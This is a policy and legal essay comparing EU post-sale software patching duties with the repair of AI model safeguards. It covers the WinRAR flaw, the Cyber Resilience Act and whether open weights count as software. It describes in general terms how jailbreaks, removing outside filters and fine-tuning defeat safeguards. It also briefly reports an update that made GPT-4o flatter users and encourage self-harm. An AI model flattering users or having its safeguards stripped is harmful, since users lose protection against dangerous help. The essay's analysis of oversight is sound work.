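# Software patching duties as a model for AI safeguards after release

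## Patching after sale, and how AI models reach their users

A software patch, or security update, changes a program after its release to remove a vulnerability (a weakness that an attacker can exploit) or at least make it harder to exploit. For a long time, software makers decided for themselves when to issue patches. That is ending in the European Union, where the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, requires manufacturers to keep dealing with vulnerabilities in hardware and software they have already sold.

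Developers of AI models face a problem that looks similar. They fit their models with safeguards, measures that keep a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions, and people find ways around them after release. An obvious idea is to require developers to keep repairing safeguards, modeled on the duty to keep patching software. Whether it would work depends on how a patch gets from the maker to a customer's machine, and on whose machine an AI model runs.

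### One flaw, from discovery to customer

WinRAR is a common program for packing files into compressed archives and unpacking them. On 18 July 2025, researchers at ESET, a security company, came across an archive with strange file paths inside it and found that attackers were exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The flaw, present even in the newest version of WinRAR, let a specially built archive place files in folders the user had never chosen. According to ESET's *Update WinRAR tools now*, the researchers contacted WinRAR's developer on 24 July. The developer fixed the flaw the same day and put out a test version, then released the finished version, 7.13, on 30 July. The flaw also received a number, CVE-2025-8088, in the public catalogue that gives security staff a common reference for each flaw.

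Six days from report to finished patch is quick. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, threatens to publish what it finds after 90 days. Even with that deadline, makers took 52 days on average to patch a flaw, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022).

Delivering the patch went much worse. WinRAR has no automatic updater, as Tom's Hardware's *Newly discovered WinRAR exploit linked to Russian hacking group* pointed out, so each user had to hear about the new version and install it by hand. Other companies' programs that relied on WinRAR's unpacking code for Windows had the same flaw, and their makers had to update them too. Half a year later, SecurityWeek's *APTs, Cybercriminals Widely Exploiting WinRAR Vulnerability* reported a warning from Google's threat analysts that state-backed groups and ordinary criminals were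 still using the flaw. Trend Micro's *Old WinRAR Flaw Fuels Attacks on Ukraine* (2026) described two groups building new attack files in April 2026, more than eight months after the patch. The company's analysts attributed this to WinRAR being outside the central tools that organisations use to update their computers. The old version could therefore stay in use even where nobody objected to the patch.

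### Why makers left to themselves patch too little

The European Commission drew up its assessment to make the case for the CRA, and much of the argument is about who bears the losses from insecure products. When attackers exploit a flaw, the user loses data and has to pay for the clean-up. Sometimes the losses fall on a third party, as when criminals take over badly secured cameras and other connected devices and use them to flood a company's website with traffic. Neither the devices' owners nor their maker suffers much. Economists call such costs externalities. Damage to a maker's reputation does little to correct for them because customers rarely leave. Replacing a product they depend on for daily work is expensive, and markets such as desktop operating systems offer few alternatives.

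Buyers also cannot easily tell a secure product from an insecure one, so few will pay extra for security, and a maker that spends money on it struggles to earn it back. The Commission cites one estimate that puts the extra effort at 19% or more of development costs. Makers also have a reason to release quickly, because in many software markets the first product to gain a large following takes most of the business. The security researcher Ross Anderson described the result in 2001 as "bad products driving out good ones". A later law-journal article, *Understanding the Regulatory Approach of the Cyber Resilience Act*, also treats the insecurity of connected products as a market failure.

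*Sell First, Fix Later*, a mathematical model of a software firm's choices, starts from the fact that a patch costs about as much to write for a thousand customers as for a million. A vendor therefore gains by releasing a product early, with more bugs, and fixing it later, when the market is larger. Buyers can accept this as long as the fix comes, but the vendor has less reason to provide it if users and third parties bear most of the harm in the meantime.

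The Commission's figures fit this account, though some are thin and the Commission used all of them to support its own bill. In a 2018 survey, 14 of 19 smartphone makers supplied security updates for less than three years. In early 2022, only about a fifth of technology companies had a public contact point for reporting a serious flaw. US evidence also fits. For *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Software Updates May Leave You Smarting*, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, looked up 184 connected products in 2024. Nearly 89% of the makers' web pages did not disclose how long updates would last, and without that information customers cannot favor products with longer support.

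The European Union's legislators accepted the diagnosis in the CRA's first recital, part of the preamble that gives the reasons for the law. They named two problems: products full of vulnerabilities that makers patch poorly and unevenly, and users who lack the understanding and information to choose secure products or use them safely.

Users are also partly at fault, since they may not install the patches that makers have a duty to write. The Commission wrote of users' "notorious neglect of urgent security updates" and listed their poor security skills among the causes that a law about products would not necessarily address directly.

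The incentives change somewhat when the maker runs the software itself. *Patching the Cloud* observes that a vendor running a program for its customers over a network bears a larger share of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it on their own machines. AI models reach people both ways, over a network and as software they run themselves.

### Weights, and the safeguards in and around them

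The AI models behind today's chatbots consist mainly of weights, which are billions of numbers learned in training rather than written by programmers. A fairly small program uses these weights to turn an input into an output. WinRAR's developer could find the faulty code and correct it, but unwanted behaviour in a model generally results from a complex interaction between the training data and the training method.

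Some safeguards are built into a model's weights. In refusal training, developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. This adjusts the weights so that the model tends to decline such requests. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model learns less of it.

Other safeguards operate outside the model. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. In account monitoring, the developer watches customers' use of the model for patterns of misuse and can close accounts. Developers layer these safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update to a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence in depth. In tests that the update summarised in late 2025, sophisticated attackers given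 ten attempts got past the safeguards about half the time. An input or method that gets past safeguards is called a safeguard bypass, or jailbreak.

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, because that training is stored in the model's weights. It comes with a classifier only if the developer publishes one too, and the user can leave the classifier switched off. Account monitoring no longer works, because there is no account to monitor. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes outside filters as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

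Safeguards inside the weights are not secure either. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, can remove refusals as well as add abilities. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of downloadable text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They write that this works on any model with enough data and effort. Developers can at most make the process laborious.

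### Three ways of supplying a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. For patching, the most important difference between these levels is who can change the running copy. Grouped this way, they reduce to two broad cases and a third in between.

A served model runs on computers that its developer controls. Users reach it over a network, through an app or an API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests. When the developer changes the model or its classifiers, every user gets the change at once without installing anything. OpenAI made such a change in April 2025, when it restored the previous version of its GPT-4o model after an update turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm.

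A model can also come installed on a device and be maintained through the vendor's own updater. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a model of about three billion weights that runs on Apple's devices, alongside a larger one on Apple's servers. The customer physically holds the weights of the on-device model, but the vendor can still update them. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), a security analysis of the models on Apple's devices, reports that some ship inside the operating system and change only when the whole system does, while others are separate packages that the device downloads. A fix to a model inside the operating system reaches the device only when the owner installs a new version of the system. On a standard device, a person with full administrator rights can read every model file but cannot overwrite those in the sealed part of the system, so the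 seal protects the installed copy from tampering without preventing someone from copying the model elsewhere.

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download, copy, run and alter them. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 reached the public this way. So did OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from a single site when Casper and colleagues wrote. They compare it with GPT-4o, noting that OpenAI could withdraw a bad version of GPT-4o but had no means of withdrawing gpt-oss-120b. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users but does not affect copies people have already downloaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of such models as a shared concern for countries, because the risks cross borders and nobody can recall the models.

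These forms overlap in practice. A company can download released weights and serve the model to its own customers. That company, not the original developer, can then change the running copy. The company also inherits any flaws already in the model, in much the same way that programs relying on WinRAR's unpacking code inherited its flaws.

### What patching depends on

Getting a repair onto customers' machines depends on five conditions. Ordinary software meets them often enough for legislators to base a patching duty on them, but AI models make each one harder to meet, for a different reason.

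1. Someone identifiable has a duty to act. WinRAR has a developer whom ESET could name and contact. A downloadable model may pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution in different countries, and Casper and colleagues warn that it then becomes hard to say who answers for the harm it does.

2. People can tell a flaw from intended behaviour. Nobody wanted WinRAR to write files into folders the user had not chosen. AI offers fewer cases as clear as that. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials, found deep uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system. Their example is a person who puts on sunglasses and so defeats a face-recognition system, which might be an attack or might just be a sunny day. There is a further complication in that a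 software flaw usually harms the person who holds the copy, while many safeguards exist to restrain that person.

3. The party with the duty learns of the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers who discover a jailbreak have no safe and reliable way to tell the company concerned.

4. A working fix exists. WinRAR's developer had one within a day. For an AI model, Musser and colleagues wrote, a fix may mean expensive retraining, may make the model worse at harmless tasks, or may not be feasible at all. They expected developers to settle for reducing the risk and to leave the underlying weakness in place. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful, writing three years later that companies can usually implement a fix once they know of a jailbreak. The two views are compatible if a fix may consist of a better classifier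 around an unchanged model, but a repair of that sort is of little use to anyone who wants to protect a downloaded copy.

5. The fix reaches the copies in use, because their holders want it or at least accept it. WinRAR fell short here although its users had every reason to want the patch. With a served model the question hardly arises. Developers of released weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update, and a user who went to the trouble of stripping out a safeguard has no wish to see it restored.

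## What EU law requires of software makers after sale

The CRA, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), lists most of its after-sale requirements in eight points in Part II of Annex I. Article 13 sets how long a manufacturer must keep meeting these requirements, and Article 14 sets what it must report to the authorities and how fast. Only the reporting duties apply to manufacturers so far, since 11 September 2026. The others start on 11 December 2027, so for now they can be judged only from the text and the Commission's interpretation of it. Commission staff set out part of that interpretation in *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (European Commission, 2025), and the Commission adopted formal guidance on 27 July 2026. Neither document is legally binding.

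### From a researcher's email to an advisory

Suppose a firm of thirty people makes a connected thermostat, the Brae, and puts it on the EU market in March 2028. Owners set the temperature from a phone app. Like most such devices, the Brae contains code its maker did not write, including an open-source (freely shared) software library that reads messages arriving over the home network.

Even before anyone finds a new flaw, point 1 requires the firm to document the Brae's components and known vulnerabilities. This includes drawing up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list that covers at least the components the product uses directly. The firm may keep the list private. When a flaw is found in shared code such as WinRAR's, the list helps the maker quickly tell whether its products are affected.

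In May 2029 a researcher discovers that a malformed message makes the Brae run any command the sender chooses. Point 6 requires the firm to provide a contact address where she can report the flaw. Point 5 requires it to have and follow a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately so that the maker can repair it before the details become public. Article 13 also requires a single point of contact for users, which cannot be only an automated chat window.

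The flaw turns out to be in the library, so the manufacturer must tell the library's maintainers and share the code of any fix it writes. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm that summarised the July guidance, the manufacturer need not tell them if it can confirm that they already know, or if the library no longer has maintainers. It cannot simply wait for them to act, because its duties cover the whole product, including components made by others. If the maintainers do not help, the European Commission's staff expect the manufacturer to find another way, for example by switching off the affected function, replacing the component or writing the patch itself.

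Point 2 contains the main duty, which is to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", but "in relation to the risks posed". Commission staff conclude that a manufacturer need not patch every flaw, and they give three examples. A smart home hub needs an immediate patch if a flaw lets remote attackers run their own code on it and so control other devices in the house. If a Wi-Fi router contains a faulty library whose functions it never uses, the manufacturer can record the flaw and remove the library in the next regular release. If an attacker could subvert an office printer only by breaking a seal, taking the machine apart and soldering wires to its circuit board, it may be enough to document the flaw and advise users.

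The Brae is similar to the smart home hub, so its maker needs to issue a patch. If the patch will take time, the maker can first tell owners how to switch off the affected feature. A manufacturer may have to withdraw or recall a product if it cannot adequately remedy a very serious flaw, but the Commission's staff expect this to happen only in exceptional cases, mainly with hardware.

The CRA does not define "without delay" as a number of days. It may mean a few days for the Brae and several months for the router, and a manufacturer that disagrees with the authorities will argue about its risk assessment rather than a date. This makes the duty more flexible than Project Zero's 90-day deadline but harder to enforce.

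Point 2 also requires the firm to supply security updates separately from new features where that is technically feasible. An owner who dislikes the app's new menus can then still install the fix. Sometimes the two cannot be separated. The Commission's staff give the example of a PDF reader whose maker must replace an unsafe component with a stricter one, after which some files no longer open. A developer that retrains an AI model to close a jailbreak will often be in the same position, because retraining has side effects.

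Point 3 requires effective and regular tests of the product's security, both before and after the patch. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary of the guidance, adds that repeating the same tests at fixed intervals is not enough. The manufacturer must review whether new threats or newly found vulnerabilities call for new tests. After the researcher's email, the Brae's tests ought to include malformed messages.

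The firm must distribute the patch securely (point 7), so that an attacker cannot pass off malicious software as a fix. Part I of the annex separately requires automatic installation by default where suitable, with an easy way for the owner to postpone updates or turn them off. The CRA does not hold the firm responsible if an owner turns them off and never installs the patch.

The firm must send out the update without delay and free of charge, with a message telling owners what they need to do (point 8). It may charge only if the product was tailored to one business customer that has agreed to other terms. Once the patch is available, the firm must also publish information about the flaw it has fixed (point 4). For the Brae, it would identify the affected versions, explain that a stranger could take over the thermostat, rate the severity of the flaw and tell owners how to check that they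 have the new version. The firm may delay publication until owners have had a chance to install the patch, but only if it can justify the view that publishing earlier would do more harm than good.

### How long the duties last

All eight points apply throughout the support period, which the manufacturer sets. Article 13 requires the period to reflect how long people can be expected to use the product. It must be at least five years unless the product has a shorter life. The CRA's preamble gives the example of a contact-tracing app for a pandemic. Some subscription software also qualifies for a shorter period, because it stops working when the customer stops paying.

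Five years is the minimum support period. The preamble says that manufacturers should provide longer support for products that people often use for longer, such as routers, operating systems and video-editing tools. It is less clear how much longer that support should last. Manufacturers may also consider how long competitors support similar products and how long the makers of important components will support their components. The Commission's staff infer that the support period need not always equal the product's full expected life. If the Brae's maker expects owners to keep their thermostats for ten years, it might be able to justify supporting them for eight, but it must record its reasons and show them to the authorities on request. If market data suggests that support periods for a type of product are too short, the Commission can set a higher minimum for that type.

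The manufacturer must tell customers, by the time of purchase, the month and year in which support ends. This is the information that Federal Trade Commission staff found missing from makers' web pages in the United States. Where technically feasible, the product must also notify its owner when support has ended.

Each batch of a product has its own support period, even if the model stays the same. In an example from the Commission's staff, a manufacturer places 10,000 identical devices on the market in January 2028 with five years of support. A distributor may still sell leftover devices from that batch after January 2033, so a buyer may get one that nobody has to patch any more. If the manufacturer produces 5,000 more in January 2030, it must set a support period for those too. A manufacturer that keeps producing a model therefore keeps extending its own obligations.

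An update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. If support for the first Braes ends in March 2036, owners must still be able to get the May 2029 patch until May 2039, but the firm does not have to write new patches after support ends. The preamble only encourages manufacturers to consider publishing the source code at that point or giving it to another company that will continue the work.

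Software makers rarely maintain every version they have released. Under Article 13, a manufacturer that has released substantially changed versions may patch only the latest one, provided that users of older versions can move to it free of charge and without paying to adapt their hardware or other software. An upgrade to a desktop operating system meets this condition if it runs on users' existing computers, but not if it needs a faster processor. If a smartphone cannot run the newest operating system, the manufacturer must keep patching the latest version the phone can run. The exception covers only the duty to remedy vulnerabilities, so the manufacturer must still accept reports about older versions and keep its disclosure policy in force for them.

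### When an update counts as a new product

Before selling a product, a manufacturer must assess whether it meets the CRA's requirements and declare that it does. If an update amounts to a "substantial modification", the law treats the changed product as a new one that must be assessed again, because the original assessment may no longer apply.

As Orrick summarises the guidance, the answer depends on whether the update changes the product's intended purpose, significantly alters its security risks or affects its compliance with the requirements. A patch that only makes the Brae reject malformed messages does none of these things. Most security updates don't either, but the Commission added a warning to the final guidance that some do. Addleshaw Goddard reports that an update intended purely to improve security can still count if it takes the product beyond its foreseen purpose or creates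 risks that the original assessment did not foresee, for instance by rerouting data or opening a new external connection. If the Brae's maker fixed the flaw by sending all messages through a new server, it might have to assess the product again.

When an update makes software count as a "new product", the manufacturer can still reuse tests and documents for the parts that the update did not touch. It must reconsider the support period, but the period does not automatically restart. The rule still gives manufacturers a small incentive to choose narrow patches over thorough redesigns, and those unsure whether an update creates a new product may lose time deciding.

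Someone other than the original manufacturer who makes a substantial modification to a product may also take on a manufacturer's duties. This matters more for AI models than for thermostats because users routinely alter models through fine-tuning.

### The reporting clock

The researcher's email about the Brae did not oblige the firm to tell any authority. Article 14 requires a report only when the manufacturer becomes aware of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. An example of a severe incident is a break-in at the manufacturer that lets attackers insert malicious code into its updates. The reporting deadlines are as follows.

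| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or mitigating measure is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

Suppose that at ten o'clock on a Monday, before the patch is ready, a security company sends the maker of the Brae thermostat convincing records of a burglar using the flaw to find out when a house is empty. By ten on Tuesday, the maker must submit an early warning that lists the EU countries where it knows the thermostat is on sale. By ten on Thursday, it must add general information about the flaw, the attack, and what the maker and its customers can do. The final report describes the flaw's severity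 and effects, the fix, and anything known about the attacker. The maker must also inform the affected owners. If it doesn't inform them in time, the authorities can.

The meaning of "aware" is therefore important. According to Orrick, the Commission wants the term read in line with existing EU rules on reporting data breaches and network incidents, under which an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach or incident has occurred. Commission staff add that Article 14 does not itself oblige manufacturers to look for attacks. A manufacturer that monitors its products closely will therefore trigger more reporting deadlines than a negligent one, although the duties to provide a contact address and test products regularly will limit how much a firm can avoid knowing once they apply.

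The same rules would have fitted the WinRAR case well. ESET had found attackers using the flaw when it contacted the developer on 24 July 2025, so the early warning would have been due the next day and the notification on 27 July. The deadline for the final report, counted from the finished patch, would have been 13 August. However, the developer owes no report, because the duty does not cover exploitation that a manufacturer knew about before 11 September 2026.

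The reporting duty also covers old products. Products already on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the CRA's other requirements unless someone substantially modifies them after that date, but their makers must already report attacks on them. The Commission's staff accept that a maker may be unable to investigate a flaw in such a product because the tools for building the old code are gone or the people who understood it have left. The maker must still report, but it doesn't have to fix the flaw. As Addleshaw Goddard notes, the Commission also made clear in its July guidance that the duty to report continues after the support period ends. If attackers exploit a Brae in 2040, four years after its support has ended, the firm must notify the authorities and warn affected owners, but the CRA does not require it to write a patch.

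Reports go through the Single Reporting Platform, a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer addresses its report to a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally the one designated by the country where the manufacturer makes its main security decisions. ENISA normally sees the report at the same time. The CSIRT then passes the report to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold, and gives the authorities that enforce the CRA the information they need.

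The platform opened on 11 September 2026, the day the duty began, but without some of its planned functions, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). It was still not live on 7 September, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA Published the List of Coordinating CSIRTs for All 27 Member States* (2026), an article in an unofficial guide to the act. ENISA had published that list of national teams on 4 September. Manufacturers had to fill in the forms by hand because the platform had no interface for receiving reports from their own systems. Voluntary reports, which the CRA allows anyone to make, had to wait for a later phase.

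ENISA has kept changing the system since. Its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page recorded an upgrade on 20 October, which included a new way for companies to invite additional staff to report on their behalf, and ENISA announced another upgrade on 4 November. Ireland's national cybersecurity centre will accept reports by email only while ENISA has officially declared the platform offline, according to the centre's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page. It is harder to tell whether the reports help anyone stop attacks, and the law allows two years for a first official answer. ENISA must analyse the trends in the reports, and the Commission must assess how well the platform works, by September 2028.

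### Fines and compensation

Each EU country sets its own rules on penalties, within ceilings fixed by the CRA. For breaches of the security requirements, or of Articles 13 and 14, the ceiling is €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling falls to €10 million or 2% for breaches of various other duties, such as those of importers and distributors, and to €5 million or 1% for giving the authorities misleading information. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €2.5 billion. The Brae's maker, with a turnover of perhaps €6 million, could be fined up to €15 million, though a fine that large is unlikely because authorities must take a company's size into account.

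Legislators meant the CRA to exempt micro and small enterprises from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, and to exempt open-source software stewards, organisations that support the development of free software, from all fines under the law. But the exemption as first published covered every paragraph on fines except the one that sets fines for late reports. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) fixed this by replacing "paragraphs 3 to 9" with "paragraphs 2 to 9". Small manufacturers are still exempt only for the 24-hour deadline, so the Brae's maker cannot be fined for sending its early warning late but can be fined for missing the 72-hour deadline.

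A fine goes to the state, but people harmed by the flaw can seek compensation under another law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by a defect even if they were not negligent.

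Under the older liability rules, a manufacturer could often defend itself by proving that the defect did not exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive removes this defence where the defect is a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe, as long as supplying them was within the manufacturer's control. If the Brae's maker never issues the patch, and intruders switch off the heating in January so that a pipe freezes, bursts and floods the owner's flat, the owner can claim for the damage without proving that the firm was careless. If the firm supplied the patch but the owner chose not to install it, the directive's preamble indicates that the firm should not be liable, because installation was outside its control.

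This shifts some of the cost of insecurity back to the makers, which is the economic reason for patching duties. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. A company whose website goes down under traffic from thousands of hijacked thermostats cannot claim compensation under this directive. This leaves mostly the CRA's fines to address harm to third parties, which is the strongest economic case for regulation.

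### Objections to the rules

The most serious objection to the reporting deadline is that it gathers knowledge of unpatched flaws in one place. A manufacturer must report a flaw within a day, usually long before it has a patch, and government teams in many countries may then learn of the flaw. In October 2023, while the bill was still under negotiation, dozens of security specialists signed an open letter warning that the collected reports would tempt hackers and that governments might use the flaws for spying.

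The final text limits the danger of leaked reports in several ways. The duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using, so at least one attacker already knows about each reported flaw. It does not cover flaws that researchers find in good faith. Even the 72-hour notification need only describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack, which is too little for an outsider to copy the attack. A national team can delay passing a report on, for example while a disclosure process is under way or when a fix is close. In particularly exceptional cases, such as when spreading the details would create an imminent high risk, the manufacturer can mark its report so that ENISA at first receives only an outline.

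These provisions reduce the danger but don't remove it. Delay is only an exception to prompt sharing. Even a general description can tell an expert where to look, and a flaw known to fifty criminal groups is much more dangerous than one known to a single group. The articles on reporting also don't expressly ban governments from using what they learn for their own intelligence work. But sharing lets other countries' teams warn hospitals or power companies that use the product while the manufacturer is still working on a patch. For AI safeguards, the balance of risk and benefit could be worse, since a jailbreak is often just text that anyone who reads it can use.

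Companies also complain of overlapping duties. If an attack on the Brae exposes customers' personal data, the firm may have to report it under the CRA and, within 72 hours, to a data protection authority. A larger company might have to file a third report under the EU's directive on network security, known as NIS 2. Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to align their procedures so that their reports of the same event are consistent. The Commission's common reading of "aware" helps, because the deadlines will tend to start running at the same time. But the promise that manufacturers need report "only once" covers only reports under the CRA. The act encourages, but does not require, EU countries to create a single national entry point for all such reports.

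The third complaint is that small manufacturers are not ready. The Commission adopted its guidance less than seven weeks before reporting began, and firms learned which national team to address only a week before. ENISA offers manuals and a helpdesk, and states that registration takes only a few minutes for someone who already has an EU login. A firm can submit up to 20 reports before the national team has verified that the person reporting represents it. To limit the teams' workload, ENISA advises firms not to register until they have something to report. This is sensible, but it means that a firm like the Brae's maker may first see the platform's forms on the day of an attack, when it also has to write a patch. The exemption from fines for missing the early-warning deadline will matter most to firms in that position.

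From December 2027, small firms will need the component list, the tests and a working update system for every new product, and someone to maintain them for at least five years in most cases. Some products will also need an assessment by an outside body, and Addleshaw Goddard warns manufacturers to book early because those bodies have limited capacity.

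## Which AI models these duties reach

The CRA binds the manufacturer of a "product with digital elements", its term for the software and hardware it covers. Whether it binds the developer of an AI model therefore depends on whether the model is such a product, or part of one. The act gives little direct help with that question. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, read the full text and found that it mentions artificial intelligence only to refer to the EU's AI Act and never mentions machine learning. The paper then discusses AI as a tool for attacking other products and leaves open how the CRA's duties fit AI products.

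The Commission has said little more. The January 2026 version of the European Commission staff's FAQ explains how the CRA relates to nine other laws, on subjects from machinery to health data, but not to the AI Act. According to Orrick, the guidance of July 2026 notes a possible overlap with the AI Act and leaves it to future guidance. One example in the March draft, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), describes AI-like behaviour without mentioning AI. In the example, an update to a program for organising emails and documents makes it profile its user and decide for itself which items to recommend or suppress. The draft treats this as a substantial modification but doesn't discuss what kind of software does the profiling. Whether the CRA covers an AI model therefore has to be worked out from the general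 definitions.

### One model, supplied in four ways

The July guidance separates products from services by where the software runs. As Addleshaw Goddard summarises it, software is a product if the user obtains it and runs it on their own side, but not if it runs elsewhere and the user only accesses it. An app installed on a phone is a product, while a web application opened in a browser normally isn't.

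The main exception is remote data processing. The CRA treats it as part of the product when the processing takes place at a distance from the product, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer developed the processing software or is responsible for its development.

Suppose that in 2028, with the CRA fully in force, a company offers a language model called Osier in four ways.

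The simplest case is a chatbot website. Visitors type questions into a browser and Osier answers from the company's servers. Nobody obtains software, so the CRA does not apply. The company may still have duties under the NIS 2 directive, which covers cloud services from medium-sized and larger providers. But that directive requires providers to secure their own systems and sets no patching duties for products.

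The company also offers a desktop app, which sends each question to the same servers and displays the answer. The app is a product even if it is little more than a packaged web page, because the guidance includes apps built with web technology that run on the user's device. The app is useless without Osier, and the same company developed both, so the served model appears to meet all three conditions. The preamble to the European Union's act gives a nearly identical example, in which a mobile app needs an API from its manufacturer's own service and the law therefore covers that service.

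The CRA therefore covers a model when people use it through an app, but not when they use the same model on the same machines through a browser. This may matter little in practice if a developer offers both, since a fix made for app users will usually reach website users too. It matters a great deal for a company that offers no app, because the duties don't apply to a model served only through a website. A developer could even avoid the duties for a served model by withdrawing its app and sending everyone to the website.

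The preamble limits the exception to processing that the product needs, and leaves out the security of the manufacturer's network as a whole. Orrick says that internal systems, such as those a company uses to build its software or distribute updates, do not count either. By the same reasoning, the computers on which the company trains Osier would probably not count.

A different firm might build a travel-planning app that sends its customers' questions to Osier through the API. *AI in every product*, a note on the CRA by the law firm CMS, explains that a business is a product's manufacturer if it builds an AI model into the product and sells the product under its own name, whether it uses an API or an open model. But the travel firm did not develop Osier and was not responsible for its development. Osier therefore does not meet the third condition, and nobody has a CRA duty to repair the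 model for this app. CMS warns that a provider's update can change a product's security assumptions overnight. The travel firm must manage the risk of depending on Osier, for instance by filtering what the app sends and receives.

Osier's third route to users is through a phone maker, which licenses a small version and installs it on every device. This is the clearest case, because the phone is a product and its maker's duties extend to every component, including those from other companies. It makes no difference if the model is delivered later. The Commission's draft treats a printer and its separately downloaded drivers as one product, because the printer cannot work without them. A model that the phone downloads after purchase to perform an advertised function should count in the same way. If the phone passes harder questions to a larger model on the phone maker's own servers, that model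 is probably remote data processing too.

Finally, the company publishes Osier's weights for anyone to download. Users run the weights on their own machines, so the weights seem to fall well inside the boundary. The duties may still not apply, because weights may not be software and publishing them for free may not be a commercial activity.

### Whether weights are software

The CRA defines software as the part of an electronic system that "consists of computer code". According to the Commission's draft, computer code can generally mean either machine code, the binary instructions that a processor executes directly, or source code, the instructions that people write in a programming language.

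Osier's weights fit neither description. The file holds numbers, not instructions, and the program that reads them can often run a different model from a different file. On this reading, the weights are data, as a photograph is data for the program that displays it, and a company that publishes only weights has not supplied software.

There is a case for reading the definition more broadly. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, another law firm's summary, takes it to include all code that enables orders to be given to a computer. Weights do something similar, since they determine nearly everything that distinguishes Osier from another model, and changing them alters its behaviour much as rewriting a program would. The CRA's preamble also describes its requirements as technology-neutral. It would be odd if the law stopped covering a function because its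 maker trained a model to perform it instead of writing code.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the maker would escape only by supplying the weights on their own. If it puts them in a phone or packages them with a program, they become part of a product that the CRA covers. The CRA's wording also favours the narrow reading. Its preamble refers to "software and data" that people share openly, which suggests that its drafters regarded the two as different. The AI Act's preamble is less helpful, because its description of open-source components as "the software and data, including models", quoted in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), leaves unclear whether a model is software or data.

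Models are usually released with configuration files as well as their numerical weights, and sometimes with programs. Some older file formats can also contain commands that run when a computer loads the model. On one of the largest repositories, security researchers found around 100 models that ran malicious code this way, according to CMS. Such code is software on any reading, and the CRA's duties apply if a manufacturer ships it in a product. But removing it does not improve a model's refusals, because those depend on the weights.

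The same doubt affects compensation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the EU's new product liability directive applies fully to released weights that form part of a commercial offering. The directive's preamble counts AI systems as software, but it also excludes information from the meaning of "product", including the content of digital files and, according to the Commission's draft, mere source code. Someone harmed by a program that runs Osier has a fairly clear basis for a claim against the program's maker. To claim against the company that published only the weights, they would first have to show that the weights are more than the content of a file.

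No court has decided either point. Bare weights more likely fall outside the CRA's definition, but the question is close enough that a developer cannot rely on that reading.

### When a free release escapes

If a court treated model weights as software, a company's duties would depend on how it released them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers any product that a business supplies commercially, even if users pay nothing for it. However, supplying free and open-source software does not count as commercial if the publisher doesn't monetise it.

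To qualify, software must have openly available source code and a licence that lets everyone use, modify and redistribute it. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b carry standard open-source licences that grant those rights, but Meta's licence for Llama 4 forbids certain uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

The source-code condition is harder to apply because a model's weights are produced by training, not written by a person. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) describes the same difficulty with the AI Act's exemption for open-source models. The Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models would not qualify if the exemption were read strictly, as requiring the training data as well as the weights, but a looser reading could let highly capable models escape scrutiny.

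The Commission's draft requires source code because, without it, people cannot in practice modify the software or put it to new uses. But people routinely fine-tune models from their weights without ever seeing the training data. The purpose of the requirement therefore supports treating published weights as their own source, even though its literal wording does not. The AI Act is more direct, defining an open model by its licence and by the publication of its weights and of information about its architecture and use. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* notes that the overlap between such models and open-source software is not immediately clear.

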